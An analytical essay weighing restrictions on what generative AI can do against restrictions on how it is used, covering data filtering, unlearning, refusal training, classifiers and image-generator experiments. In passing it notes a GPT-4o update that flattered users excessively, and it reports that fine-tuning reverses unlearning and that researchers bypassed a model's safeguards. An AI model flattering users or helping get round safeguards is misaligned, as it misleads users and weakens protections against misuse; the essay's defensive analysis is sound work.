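# Restricting what generative AI can do or how it is used: which better prevents misuse

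## The two kinds of restriction and how to compare them

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video. Most people use them for ordinary work and amusement, but some use them for scams, blackmail or fake sexual images of real people. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetence.

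Developers and governments can try to reduce misuse in two broad ways. A capability-level restriction makes a model, or the people who have it, less able to produce some kind of output. A use-level restriction leaves the ability in place but blocks, detects or punishes certain uses of it. For example, a developer restricts an image generator's capability by removing nude photographs from its training data, but restricts its use by training on the photographs and then blocking requests for nudes.

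Many developers use both kinds of restriction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, call this layering defence-in-depth, meaning that if one safeguard fails, another may still work. The practical question is therefore how much misuse each kind prevents and what drawbacks it has.

### From training data to harm

During training, a program adjusts a generative model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output, until the model reproduces patterns in a collection of data. In data filtering, the developer removes material about a subject from that collection before training so that the model does not learn it. OpenAI, for example, removed violent and sexual images from the training set of its image generator DALL-E 2. One drawback is that, as Clifford points out in *Preventing AI Misuse*, a developer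 can filter data only before training the model.

Unlearning alters the weights of a finished model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge or skills, such as knowledge of biological weapons or the ability to draw photorealistic nudes. Researchers who work on image models often call it concept erasure. Unlearning is usually a kind of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Companies and researchers also use fine-tuning to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, but others can use it to restore knowledge or skills that a developer suppressed.

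Refusal training is also a form of fine-tuning. The developer gives the model examples of requests to decline, or rewards it for declining them, until it declines similar requests from users.

The developer next decides how to release the model. It can keep the weights on servers it controls and offer a hosted model, which users reach only through its app or programming interface, or it can publish the weights as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a finer scale, from models that outsiders cannot access, through chat apps and programming interfaces (some of which let customers fine-tune the model), to downloads that include the training code and data. For misuse, the largest step on this scale is making the weights downloadable, because the model then runs on the user's machine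 and the developer cannot see how it is used.

A company that hosts a model can place a safety classifier around it, a separate program that scores requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as prohibited. The company also sets terms of service, a contract that lists forbidden uses and lets the company warn or ban customers who break it. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. All five forbid incitement to violence, four forbid bullying, and only Anthropic's and OpenAI's discuss the development of weapons. Open-weight models often carry similar rules in their licences. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), breaking the rules for Meta's Llama 4 triggers termination of the licence, and breaking those for Google's Gemma triggers restrictions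 on usage. In either case, the user may already have the model file.

Law usually comes last. It makes certain uses an offence or allows the user to be sued for damages, and it applies even to people who never agreed to a company's terms. It can apply before any harm occurs because, as Anderljung and Hazell observe, legal sanctions often cover attempts. Watermarks and labels on AI-generated content also act late, but they mainly limit the damage from misuse that has already happened.

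### Border cases

Refusal training belongs with use-level restrictions, even though it changes the weights as unlearning does, because the model retains the ability to do what it refuses. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes safety training as modifying "surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities".

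That reasoning raises a problem for unlearning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading unlearning methods within dozens of steps, where each step is one small update to the weights. A skill that returns so quickly may never have been removed. Unlearning still counts as a capability-level restriction because it aims to remove skills, but whether a given method removes anything has to be tested experimentally.

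Withholding weights is harder to categorize. It counts as a capability-level measure because it changes who holds the model, though the model itself loses no ability. But much of its value lies in making use-level controls enforceable. A host can run classifiers, keep logs, ban accounts and fix a fault for every user at once, whereas a person with a private copy can switch the classifier off and has no account to lose. So when a classifier on a hosted service stops a misuse, the decision to keep the weights private is partly responsible, and there is no clean way to separate the two effects.

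Identity checks and account bans are use-level restrictions, even though they too decide who gets the ability, because the host applies them to a model it continues to run and can tighten or relax them for each account. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one underlying model in two forms with the same abilities but different controls. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September (Anthropic, 2026).

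A law that punishes a use is a use-level restriction, but one that forbids the release of a model's weights works as a capability-level restriction, even though the state enforces it.

Other writers classify restrictions differently, which affects how to read their conclusions. Anderljung and Hazell sort measures by where each interrupts the "Misuse Chain", the steps from a misuser's first access to the eventual harm. Their "modify capabilities" category includes content filters and restrictions on particular users as well as filtered training data. They count what the user is able to do, not just what the model can do, so a filter that stops a user limits capabilities even if the model is unchanged. Their argument that some restrictions on capabilities are warranted would therefore cover a classifier on a hosted service. The Frontier Model Forum's division is closer to the one used above,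 with separate headings for limiting capabilities, shaping behaviour, detecting misuse and controlling access. Bengio and colleagues group technical safeguards by stage, so they put refusal training with data filtering among the techniques for developing safer models.

### Detection and false-positive rates

Data filters and safety classifiers both have to separate harmful material from harmless material. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety, notes that developers can use similar classifiers to screen live requests and clean training data. Two rates describe how well these tools work: the detection rate, which is the share of harmful items they flag, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items they flag.

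Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The classifier blocks 90 harmful requests and misses 10. It also blocks 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests, about 11 for every harmful one it blocks. When misuse is this rare, even a 1% false-positive rate means that most of the people the classifier blocks have done nothing wrong.

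Developers can adjust the threshold, and a stricter one catches more misuse but also blocks more innocent requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company set its classifiers to block requests it knew were probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

Partial figures can mislead. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That number includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, which makes it a poor guide to the effect on biologists, most of whose requests in their field went to a weaker model. A later classifier blocked over 99% of attempts with one bypass technique, but that figure doesn't measure how well it detects misuse in general.

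The same errors have different consequences when filtering training data. If a filter misses a harmful document, the model may learn from it. If it discards a harmless one, every later user gets a model with slightly less knowledge, and no refusal message alerts them to the gap. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model but discarded many harmless documents.

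### What "better" means

Blocking a request may not prevent the harm, because the user can switch to another tool that does the same thing, which is called substitution. For example, someone turned away by a mainstream image service may go to a nudification tool, software that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. The first test of a restriction is therefore how much misuse it prevents after substitution. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related idea for open-weight releases, "marginal risk", which is the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies.

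A case from June 2026 shows how the test works. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. On that evidence, closing the gap in Fable 5 would do very little to hinder an attacker. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it made the right comparison. However, if each developer points to what its rivals already offer, none has a reason to hold back, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions to risk can accumulate into a large one.

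The second test is how much a restriction hinders legitimate users. In response to the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, and the company says the classifier flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Anderljung and Hazell call the general problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, the balance between the harm a restriction prevents and the legitimate value it destroys. Much of the knowledge a model would need to help design a dangerous pathogen also helps with vaccines, so removing that knowledge from the model hinders vaccine researchers as well as attackers. A classifier at least allows exceptions for people the host has vetted.

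The third test is durability, meaning how long a restriction holds against a determined user. A durability result means little unless it states how much effort the attacker made. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that sophisticated attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. A test that allowed only one attempt would have shown a lower success rate. It also matters who does the testing. Papers that propose defences for open-weight models often report resistance to thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues put the best result under testing by other researchers at only several hundred steps. They add that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A weak barrier can still be worth having, since many would-be misusers lack the skill or patience to get around it, but it offers little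 protection against a harm that one expert could cause alone.

The last test is whether anyone can reverse the measure if it proves wrong. Developers can reverse hosted controls quickly. After the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended both models for all users. It began to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations after an approval on June 26, and reopened Fable 5 on July 1 with the new classifier in place. Data filtering is slower to correct, because developers may discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run and may have to start again. A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot recall them after that. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company returned its hosted GPT-4o to an earlier version after outsiders found that an update made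 the model flatter users excessively. It cannot do the same for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download over three million times a month.

### The kinds of evidence

No single method can apply all four tests. Bengio and colleagues say that one of the main problems for policymakers is the shortage of evidence on how safeguards perform in real use, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. The law also generally bars researchers from generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to find out whether a model can produce it, so they test a harmless proxy and then have to argue that the result applies to CSAM.

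| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Which conditions favour stepping in early or late | The answer depends on quantities that nobody has measured well |
| Experiments on removing abilities or knowledge | Whether an ability is gone, and how much effort brings it back | Researchers rely on proxies, and attackers may try methods that they did not |
| Tests of classifiers | Detection and false-positive rates | Test requests differ from real traffic, and developers often run the tests themselves |
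| Observation of hosted image generators | What a service blocks before and after a change of rules | Users who leave for another tool drop out of sight |
| Studies of open-weight releases | How far a model and its altered versions spread | A download is not a use, and private copies leave no record |
| Voice-cloning cases | How misuse happens outside the laboratory | Known cases are a skewed sample, and investigators often cannot identify the tool |
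| Enforcement records | How many accounts, posts or offenders a rule has reached | Counts rise with the effort of enforcers as well as with misuse |
| Surveys | Harm that victims never reported | People misremember, conceal their own conduct or do not know that someone targeted them |

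## What theory predicts about each kind of restriction

Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse Chain divides the route from an AI model to a harm into three stages. Someone first obtains the capabilities they need. They then carry out the misuse, which causes harm, for example when a fake image spreads on social media. Afterwards, police, courts and companies respond. Measures can interrupt the chain at any stage. A developer can withhold a model, a platform can take down the image, and a court can punish the person who made it.

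In this scheme, capabilities include more than AI. A person who wants to use a toxin that a model designed also needs ingredients and equipment, and a propagandist needs social media accounts that look authentic. Governments can therefore restrict these other things instead of the model. For chemical weapons, Anderljung and Hazell think such controls probably matter more than controls on the model. An early measure can also make later ones more effective, even if it prevents no misuse itself. For example, a watermark helps a platform recognise and label a fake image, though it does not stop anyone from generating one.

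In a 2023 summary of their paper, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell advise developers and policymakers to act late in the chain where they can, because restrictions on capabilities are often blunt. Someone who acts late can see what the misuser produced and did with it, which a developer can't know when deciding what a model should learn. A question about the best ways to break into a network might come from a criminal or from a professional testing the network's defences. Societies also mostly deal with intentional harm late, by punishing crimes rather than controlling the means, though there are many exceptions. Commercial drones hover in place when they reach built-in virtual boundaries, and the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts many precursors as well as the weapons.

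### Weighing harm against value

To judge whether a restriction has a favourable Misuse-Use Tradeoff, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

The Targetedness Ratio compares what the restriction does to misuse with what it does to legitimate use:

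Targetedness Ratio = (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate) × (average effect on the misuses it catches ÷ average effect on the uses it catches)

The last fraction allows for restrictions that do not completely stop the uses they target. When a classifier blocks a request, a novelist may rephrase it and lose only a minute, while a scammer may give up. The product of the two ratios is the harm averted divided by the value lost, so a restriction does more good than harm when the product is above 1.

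Anderljung and Hazell's equation for the Targetedness Ratio divides the percentage fall in the harm from misuse by the percentage fall in the value of use, but their definition in words reverses the two. The calculations here follow the equation, which agrees with the rest of their paper, where they call a high ratio desirable. As an example of a tool that may not be targeted enough, they mention an OpenAI classifier for AI-written text with a detection rate of 26% and a false-positive rate of 9%, which gives a ratio of about 2.9 before accounting for any difference in effects.

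As an invented example, suppose that people use a model 1,000,000 times for legitimate purposes and misuse it 1,000 times. Each legitimate use is worth 1 unit, and each misuse does 200 units of harm. Misuse then does 200,000 units of harm against 1,000,000 units of value, a Value Ratio of 0.2. A classifier that stops 90% of misuse and 1% of legitimate use has a Targetedness Ratio of 90, and multiplying the two ratios gives 18. Removing the capability stops 95% of misuse and 5% of legitimate use, for a Targetedness Ratio of 19 and a product of 3.8. Both measures are worthwhile on their own, but these results change when the developer combines them or when misusers respond.

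| Situation (all figures invented) | Harm averted | Value lost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 180,000 | 10,000 | +170,000 |
| Removal alone | 190,000 | 50,000 | +140,000 |
| Removal added after the classifier | 19,000 | 49,500 | −30,500 |
| Removal added after the classifier, each misuse 100 times worse | 1,900,000 | 49,500 | +1,850,500 |
| Removal added after the classifier, half of blocked misusers switch tools | 9,500 | 49,500 | −40,000 |
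| Removal, after everyone has switched off the classifier | 190,000 | 50,000 | +140,000 |
| Removal, classifier switched off and half of blocked misusers switch tools | 95,000 | 50,000 | +45,000 |

Adding removal to the classifier looks like a poor choice because the classifier has already stopped most of the misuse, leaving only 100 cases, while nearly all the legitimate use is still there to be damaged. Removal stops 95 of those 100 cases at a loss of 49,500 units, so it is worthwhile only if each misuse does more than about 521 units of harm. If each does 20,000 units of harm, removal is easily worthwhile. This calculation assumes that removal works as well on the people who got past the classifier as on everyone else, but they may be the most skilled misusers, and so the most able to restore a missing ability.

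The severe case also shows why a developer should not just choose the measure with the higher ratio. When each misuse does 20,000 units of harm, the classifier still has a much higher product, 1,800 against 380. But removal alone would avert 1,000,000 more units of harm than the classifier alone, and cost only 40,000 more.

If half of the blocked misusers find another tool, every measure in the example prevents half as much harm. The classifier then averts 90,000 units of harm rather than 180,000, which is still far more than legitimate users lose. If half of the blocked legitimate users also find another tool, their loss halves too, so a measure that was worthwhile remains worthwhile. A restriction loses the most value when misusers can switch easily and legitimate users can't.

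The effect is larger when the classifier can be switched off. If the developer publishes the weights and everyone switches it off, the classifier prevents no misuse, and removing the ability from the model goes from an extra measure with large drawbacks to the only one that still works. But if misusers can restore the ability by fine-tuning, as they can with the leading unlearning methods that Casper and colleagues reviewed, removing it fails too, and legitimate users who lack the skill to restore it still go without it.

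### Three conditions for restricting capabilities

Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting capabilities is warranted when measures at other stages are insufficient, the potential harm is large, and a targeted measure exists.

Their example of a case where later measures are not enough is nuclear weapons. Defending against them is difficult and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to limit who can obtain them. In the invented example, this corresponds to the case where the classifier no longer works.

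The harm may outweigh the system's benefits, as with DeepNude, an early nudification tool. A restriction that makes such a system worthless is, in their words, "a blessing, not a curse". Or the harm may be very large in absolute terms but smaller than the benefits, as with a drug-discovery model that can also design toxins. That justifies spending more to develop a restriction that prevents the harm while keeping the benefits.

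Hosted classifiers, which Anderljung and Hazell also class as restrictions on capabilities, meet the targeting condition better than data filtering does. The host can monitor users' outputs over time and investigate only those whose outputs repeatedly look suspicious, whereas data filtering affects every user.

It is less clear whether all three conditions must hold. The paper lists them together, but Anderljung and Hazell say in their summary that restrictions are most warranted when "some or all" of them do. The formula supports the looser version, since a very high Value Ratio can make up for poor targeting. In the 2025 version, published in *AI & Society* with Moritz von Knebel as a third author, they kept the three conditions in the abstract but added that restrictions are warranted "in some circumstances" when the conditions are met. They also added the screening of DNA synthesis orders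 as an example of a control on something other than AI. Both changes make the claim slightly more cautious without altering the abstract's framework.

### Harm depends on context

The formula takes the detection and false-positive rates as given. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that for many kinds of misuse no restriction on a model could achieve good rates. Their example in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, is phishing emails, which are ordinary emails that ask the recipient to click on a link or open an attachment. The malicious content is in the linked page or the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. Making a model refuse to write phishing emails would therefore require making it refuse to write any emails.

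Narayanan and Kapoor find that other kinds of misuse can also rely on requests that look harmless. A disinformation campaign can use a model to summarise news stories accurately and add the misleading context separately. Most questions that would arise in making a biological weapon are about bioengineering in general. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they add that the steps of an attack may each be harmless, while the plan connecting them exists only in the attacker's own software. A developer could give the model more information about each user to help it judge their intentions, but this would create new risks, such as the theft of personal data.

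If a restriction cannot distinguish misuse from legitimate use, its detection rate equals its false-positive rate, and the Targetedness Ratio falls to 1 (assuming it affects everything it catches equally). Such a restriction is worthwhile only when the Value Ratio is above 1, meaning that misuse of the ability does more harm in total than legitimate use does good. That could be true of nudification, but it is very unlikely to be true of writing emails.

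This argument counts more against capability-level restrictions than use-level ones. Data filtering and unlearning take effect before anyone makes a request, so they cannot use context. A classifier can examine the request itself, while an analyst reviewing an account may have hundreds of requests to examine, and perhaps evidence of an actual attack. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor consider it far easier to identify misuse afterwards than to build safety into the model. They want the main defences to be even further downstream, in email scanners and the screening of orders for biological materials.

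But context doesn't always matter. CSAM is harmful however it is used, so Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for it. They originally made another for nonconsensual intimate images, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether someone consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to block all nudes, because that would hinder legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would. In effect, they accept a blunt restriction where the Value Ratio is favourable. They also concede that training models to refuse harmful requests can make casual misuse harder.

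Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), makes the general point that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, but its method is compatible with O'Keefe's. It recommends starting from a harm and working back to the places where someone could intervene, including datasets, models, organisations and professional training. This would probably lead to the email system for phishing, and could well lead to the training data for CSAM.

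### Removed abilities and recombination

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) applies the context argument to unlearning, noting that people can use innocuous outputs in harmful ways that no change to a model could anticipate. It also describes a problem specific to removal. Generative models produce things that were not in their training data, so deleting every example of something may still leave a model able to assemble it from what remains.

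The paper illustrates this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. The training set contained no unlicensed copies of copyrighted Mickey Mouse pictures, but it did contain personal photographs in which the character appeared, and the model can still generate images that resemble him. This is strictly a case of incomplete removal, since Mickey Mouse was in the photographs. The paper's hypothetical case is closer to true recombination. A developer deletes all the data about one person, but the model has learned from many similar people. When a user supplies public facts about that person, such as their address, the model combines these with what it learned about the others and reveals something about the person's health. Experiments have since found that image generators also recombine visual concepts.

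A developer who tries to prevent misuse by removing training data has to decide how much to remove. To stop a model from drawing Spider-Man, it could remove only the copyrighted images, but the model may still learn the character from photographs of people in Halloween costumes. It could instead remove everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, which might work but would make the model worse for many other purposes. Both options lower the Targetedness Ratio, the first because it stops too little misuse and the second because it stops too much legitimate use. The effects on other knowledge are also hard to predict, because removing one set of facts may change how the model answers seemingly unrelated questions.

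According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, truly removing knowledge often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and may make the model less useful. Many methods therefore only suppress the output.

Imperfect removal can still be worthwhile. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* acknowledges that deleting data may make similar outputs less likely, and in the formula a partial reduction in misuse still counts. The size of the reduction probably depends on how much the model would have to infer from the data that remains. An image generator learns what bodies and skin look like from many harmless pictures, so it has little left to infer to produce a nude. A long technical procedure in which every detail has to be right should be much harder to reconstruct from general chemistry. This gives some reason to expect removal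 to work better for specialised knowledge than for images, although it would help less against someone who already had the missing details.

Classifiers largely avoid the problem because they can judge a finished output regardless of how the model produced it. But a filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him, probably because its developer trained it on pictures of him. A company might therefore remove some information from its model and still have to keep it elsewhere in its system.

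### Misusers can switch tools

Even a restriction that works perfectly on one model achieves little if misusers can get the same results from another. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why alternatives tend to multiply. They treat a model's performance, p, as a function of the money, i, that its developer spends on computing power:

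p = f(i)

The function f combines how many computing operations a dollar buys with how much performance a developer gets from those operations. Both improve over time, so each year the same spending produces a better model, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect, and the same performance costs less, which they call the access effect. For example, the cost of training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

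The access effect means that, over time, more developers can reproduce any given ability. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-3, which was exceptional in 2020. As the number of developers grows, so does the chance that some will release models without safeguards or work in countries that do not require any. Models may also be stolen or leaked.

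This is a problem for both kinds of restriction. Bernardi and colleagues include content filters and terms of service among the measures that become less feasible, because each applies only to the models of the developer that adopts it. By contrast, if a state makes it a crime to create a fake nude of a real person, anyone within its jurisdiction who does so breaks the law whichever tool they use, though finding and prosecuting them is difficult.

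Anderljung and Hazell respond to the substitution argument when they discuss a drug-discovery model that two researchers used to predict over 40,000 toxins. The researchers had built the model from public data and software, so others could build their own. Anderljung and Hazell would still restrict access to such models, because they think it is worthwhile to reduce the number of people who can cause harm even if some still can. This argument, like the argument for any weak barrier, is less convincing when one capable person is enough to cause the harm, and it hardly applies when the alternative is a website that anyone can find with a search engine.

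The model that Pilz and colleagues propose helps to predict which abilities are worth restricting. Because of the performance effect, the companies that spend the most on computing power keep reaching new abilities first, so for a while misusers have no equally good alternative. This advantage shrinks when an application has a performance ceiling. For instance, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one now makes little difference. Some misuse may have a similar ceiling. Once a fake image is convincing, a more advanced image generator adds little, and an older model that the misuser can run at home is good enough. A restriction by a leading company should therefore prevent more misuse of the newest cyberattack abilities than of image generation, unless the company's image generator is much easier to use than its rivals.

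### Restrictions can buy time

The access effect suggests that most restrictions on models will eventually stop working, but a temporary restriction can still be valuable if people use the time to prepare. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, develops this idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which criticises proposals to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. A policy concerned only with the most advanced models can focus on a few very expensive projects, but one meant to keep terrorists from acquiring a fixed capability, such as help for a novice attacking a power grid, has to cover more and cheaper systems every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon required less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under scrutiny because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

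She proposes that governments instead use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period after they learn what misusers will soon be able to do and before that ability spreads. In that time, operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their security, and health authorities could stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open-weight models, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

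Suppose, as a second example, that an adequate defence takes 12 months to build and that an ability spreads three months after experts first see it coming. If work on the defence begins at once, society is still exposed for nine months. Withholding the weights for six more months cuts the exposure to three. But if nobody begins work until the first attack, the extra six months delay the harm without shortening the exposure.

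Bernardi and colleagues give a more general account of what people can do with the time. They distinguish measures that make harmful use harder or riskier, measures that stop it from succeeding, and measures that limit the damage if it succeeds. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, a company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, train them to recognise suspicious messages, and plant false documents among its files so that a thief cannot tell which are genuine. These measures work whichever model the attacker uses, so they usefully complement restrictions that attackers can weaken by switching models.

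The need to prepare also affects which restriction to choose. If a developer removes cybersecurity skills from its models, defenders lose them too, and *AI as Normal Technology* warns that determined attackers could then train their own tools while defenders had none. A developer that withholds the weights but gives defenders hosted access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, lets them find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers have comparable models. This advantage is smaller, and the case for removing an ability altogether is stronger, in fields where better technology favours the attacker. Pilz and colleagues give biotechnology as a possible example, since even a superior model may not provide a defence in time.

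In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan question how much time restrictions can gain. They estimate that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but worry that relying on it leaves society vulnerable to a single breakthrough that makes powerful models cheap to train. They also doubt that the US government would use the delay well. It can restrict a handful of companies by executive order, whereas stronger defences require legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, so restrictions are a tempting substitute for preparation.

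Toner would agree with much of this. She favours only limited efforts to slow the spread of models, and admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive together. The disagreement is mostly about whether governments will act on a warning, which depends more on politics than on AI. The argument also applies only to abilities that have not yet spread. People can already make fake nudes with software on their own computers. Withholding a new model's weights leaves those tools in circulation, so society has to adapt while the harm is happening.

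## Experiments on removing abilities from image generators

Companies were already filtering training data when image generators became widely available in 2022. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise violent and sexual images, then removed the images they flagged from a collection of hundreds of millions. It set the classifiers to miss as little as possible, because training the model on more images later would be much easier than removing something it had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's rules.

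To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit material on request, though OpenAI gave no figures. It also produced images of almost only men when asked for a CEO. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% but "man" by only 6%, possibly because the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often. OpenAI then gave extra weight in training to images resembling those it had removed, which shrank both changes to about 1%.

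OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that the company relaxed its broad filters for the next version, partly to keep more images of women, and added narrower ones for graphic sexual material. An early version of DALL-E 3 could still produce sexual images, so OpenAI also relied on refusals and classifiers, which it could do because it hosts the model.

Stability AI, which publishes the weights of its Stable Diffusion models, had no such fallback. It filtered sexual content from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, reasoned that an open model could include children or pornography but not both (Fortune, 2022). Some users objected to the loss of nudes, and according to The Decoder, Mostaque replied that they could fine-tune the model to bring them back. People who want to misuse the model can also fine-tune it to restore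 what was removed.

The filter had also thrown out many harmless pictures of people. In December 2022, Stability AI loosened it for version 2.1 (*Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22*). The filtering was also incomplete. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) cites two later studies that obtained sexually explicit images from the 2.x models.

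These releases show that filtering is imperfect, but not how much it helps. That requires models that differ only in their training data.

### How much filtering reduces unsafe images

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on versions of a dataset with different shares of unsafe images. The original dataset contained 7.9 million captioned images, all made by other AI models. A classifier marked 1.2% of them as unsafe, a label that covered nudity, sex, violence, hate, self-harm, weapons and several other subjects. The researchers gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them intended to elicit something unsafe, and used the same classifier to judge the results.

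| Training data | Share of outputs classified as unsafe |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe images | 26.4% |
| 5% unsafe images | 25.5% |
| 1.2% unsafe images (the original collection) | 20.6% |
| No images flagged by the classifier | 16.6% |
| No images flagged by any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| No flagged images, using real pictures from the web | 23.1% |
| No flagged images, then fine-tuning on harmless pictures | 25.3% |

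Removing every flagged image from the original collection therefore prevented only about a fifth of the unsafe outputs. Friedrich and colleagues also report a 35% reduction on the hostile prompts, but that figure compares the filtered model with the one trained on 5% unsafe images, four times the share in the original collection.

Filtering made a difference to the share of unsafe outputs only when someone was trying to get unsafe images. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1% of outputs, roughly the classifier's error rate, were flagged as unsafe regardless of the training data. Filtering also did not lower standard measures of image quality.

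A model that had seen no flagged images still produced many unsafe ones. In case the filter had missed some, Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged. This discarded another 14.7% of the collection but lowered the rate of unsafe outputs by only three percentage points. The synthetic training pictures did not seem to be the cause either, since a model trained on filtered pictures from the web did worse. The researchers conclude by elimination that the generator probably assembles unsafe images from individually harmless parts, though they did not observe this directly.

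The text encoder, which converts a prompt into numbers the image generator can use, was part of the problem. When the researchers replaced it with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings, the filtered model's rate fell to 9.6%, less than half the original model's rate. Filtering and replacing the encoder worked better together than either did alone.

Filtering also had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content, while the researchers found no significant relationship for hate or self-harm. Having examples of nudity evidently helps a model generate it, which partly contradicts the expectation that a model can easily infer nudity from pictures of clothed people. A hateful image, by contrast, may consist entirely of ordinary things in a humiliating arrangement, so there is no obvious set of pictures to remove. Friedrich and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested 17 open-weight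 generators released between 2022 and early 2026. The overall share of unsafe outputs rose by about six percentage points a year, but nudity stayed flat, possibly because developers filter for it specifically.

The last row of the table is the most discouraging for developers because the model became less safe without anyone attacking it. The researchers fine-tuned it on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe, as a company might do to improve its product, and the unsafe share of its output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. A likely reason is that the model became better at drawing everything, including unsafe scenes. Models trained on more unsafe images also became less safe, so the filtered model kept some of its advantage, but its lead over the worst model shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

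### Filtering out children to prevent CSAM

Recombination is a particular problem in preventing CSAM. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none. Besides removing known CSAM from the training data, the developer therefore has to remove either the pictures of children or the pornography.

A more drastic option is to remove all pictures of people from the training data. OpenAI did this with a version of GLIDE, and its researchers could not get that version to draw anyone, but few customers would want such a model. The child-protection organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human instead recommend keeping pictures of children out of training data that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu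 and colleagues were the first to test whether removing pictures of children works. They chose to remove children rather than sexual content because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

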